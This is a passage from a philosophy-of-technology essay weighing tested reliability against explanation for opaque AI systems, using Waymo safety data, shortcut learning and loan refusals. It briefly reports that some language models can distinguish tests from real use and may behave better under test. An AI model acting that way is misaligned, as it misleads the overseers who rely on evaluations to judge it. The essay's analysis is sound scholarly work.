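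Kusano and his co-authors worked for Waymo. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the crash reports behind them are public because the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to file them. But the companies write those reports themselves, and NHTSA's data don't include the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Estimating the rate for human drivers also takes judgement, since many people never report minor crashes to the police. An earlier study by Waymo staff and the insurer Swiss Re avoided part of this problem by counting liability claims. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

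These results deserve serious weight because they are large, come from different kinds of records and point in the same direction. A passenger in one of these cities who chooses a Waymo over a human driver because of them is justified, even though she knows nothing about why the car brakes when it does.

The record shows much less about deaths. Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. A fleet as deadly as the average American driver would have roughly a one in four chance of covering that distance without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo wasn't to blame, but the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes deaths of that kind, so a fair comparison can't leave them out. The fleet has grown quickly since September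 2025 and may well have passed 275 million miles by now, but those miles come from several versions of the software.

### What a good record leaves out

A reliability record is evidence only about conditions like those in which it was collected. Waymo began offering the public motorway rides in November 2025, and its earlier miles on city streets are limited evidence of how its cars would handle a tyre lying in the fast lane. Durán and Jongsma make the same point about Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. Schuster and Boge add that it is unclear how to judge when test evidence is sufficient and sufficiently diverse. Kalra and Paddock's formula covers the amount of evidence but not its diversity, so three hundred million miles in dry weather would satisfy it.

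American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. The district said at least five of these cases came after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December. Because no child had been hit, the problem did not show up in the crash statistics, which remained as good as ever. The statistics did not help with the repair either. Engineers had to work out why the cars moved off, and the district's count suggests that their first answer was wrong or incomplete.

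Shortcuts are a worse problem because a system that relies on them can still pass the test. The COVID-19 networks were relying on text markers in the X-rays, and testing them on more X-rays from the original sources would only have increased confidence in them. Some recent language models can also distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better during tests.

More varied testing would eventually catch most of these faults, so a defender of reliabilism is partly right to say that the examples prove only the need for such testing. But in practice people need some idea of what a system might be relying on before they can choose new tests, and even a rough, unreliable explanation can supply one.

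### When somebody is owed reasons

Tested reliability concerns whether a system's decisions are likely to be good. Some philosophers object that this is the wrong question to ask when one person or institution makes decisions about another. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests within institutions that have power over them. To plan, they need to know the rules, and to challenge mistakes, they need to know how the rules produced a particular outcome. On her view, a perfectly accurate system could still wrong the people it judges if it left them unable to do either.

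*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* applies a similar argument to patients, who want to make their own choices or at least share them with a doctor. A black box's processing arguably can't count as reasons for a patient, because she can't follow or evaluate it. Durán and Jongsma reasonably answer that she needs a choice of treatments, which a doctor can give her without explaining the algorithm. A system that ranks treatments by expected survival may be no use to a patient who cares more about avoiding pain, but the doctor can offer her several options with their risks and side effects, and explain what each would mean for her.

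Tested reliability is enough for a patient because she can turn down the AI's advice. A loan applicant also needs an explanation, because the bank has made a decision about her and she can't object to it without knowing the reasons.

In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino think people will trust a robot's ethical decisions only after repeated good experiences with them, and only if the decisions are predictable and can be explained afterwards. They imagine a robot that correctly calculates the best outcome in a complicated choice about whom to save. The people watching can't do the calculation and conclude that the robot acted wrongly. Without an explanation they can't assess the decision, so they have no grounds for trusting the robot even though it was right.

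One might answer that a long record of right decisions would give them grounds. But somebody would have to mark each decision as right or wrong to compile such a record. With a car that is mostly easy, because a crash is a crash. With a choice about whom to save there is no agreed answer to mark against, and the observers have nothing to judge by except the reasons. This is probably the most serious limit on reliabilism. It needs outcomes that people can check independently, and for some decisions there aren't any. (Alaieri and Vellino's preferred remedy is a robot that applies explicit ethical principles in a deterministic way. Determinism alone wouldn't help much, as a deep network with fixed weights can be perfectly deterministic and still opaque.)

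### A grasp, a braking car and a refused loan

How much transparency a decision needs therefore depends on what is at stake, how well people can test the system, and whether anyone is entitled to contest the result. Three decisions that deep networks might make need very different amounts of transparency.

| | Warehouse robot picks up a box | Robotaxi brakes, or doesn't | Bank refuses a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
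| Cost of a mistake | A dropped box | Injury or death | Lost home, business or phone contract |
| Testing | Thousands of tries a day, with an obvious result | Millions of miles for injuries, hundreds of millions for deaths | Slow, and the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Who may contest it | Hardly anyone | Injured people, regulators, courts | The applicant |
| Transparency needed | Measured failure rate | Crash rates by condition and software version, logs, and causes after a serious failure | True and specific reasons for this decision |

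If the warehouse owner will accept one dropped box in a thousand, the rule of three requires about 3,000 grasps without a drop, which takes five hours for a robot that picks up 600 boxes an hour. When the supplier changes the software, the owner can repeat the whole test the next day. Finding out why the network gripped a particular box by its left edge would waste money. This changes if people work within reach of the arm, but even then a simple limit on the arm's speed and force, which engineers can read and check, may protect them better than any explanation of the grasp.

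The robotaxi is a mixed case. A passenger can reasonably rely on its safety record if that record covers roads and weather like hers. Regulators need more, because averages can hide a problem in a particular situation, such as meeting a school bus. They should get the record broken down by situation and software version, with enough access to check it. After a death, investigators need the log, and engineers need to find the cause or they won't know whether they have fixed it. Engineers don't need to explain each of the many thousands of times a day that the fleet brakes uneventfully, but an honest company would look into some of the odd cases, such as hard braking on an empty road, before one hurts somebody.

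Tested reliability is a much weaker substitute for explanation when a bank refuses a loan than when a robot grasps an object. The bank can measure how many of its borrowers default, but it can't measure how many of the people it turned away would have repaid, so it may never discover that it refuses good customers from one part of town. Even if its model is right about 95% of applicants, 50,000 in every million get the wrong answer, and an applicant can't tell from the accuracy figure whether she is one of them. A credit agency may have confused her file with that of someone with the same name. She could prove that in five minutes if she knew that the refusal depended on a 2023 default that wasn't hers.

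The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure the agency actually applied. For tables of data like these, the bank can usually get a readable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one. It therefore has little excuse for using a model whose decisions it can't explain. The owner of a grasping robot doesn't have that alternative, because the robot has to work from camera images, but mostly doesn't need it.
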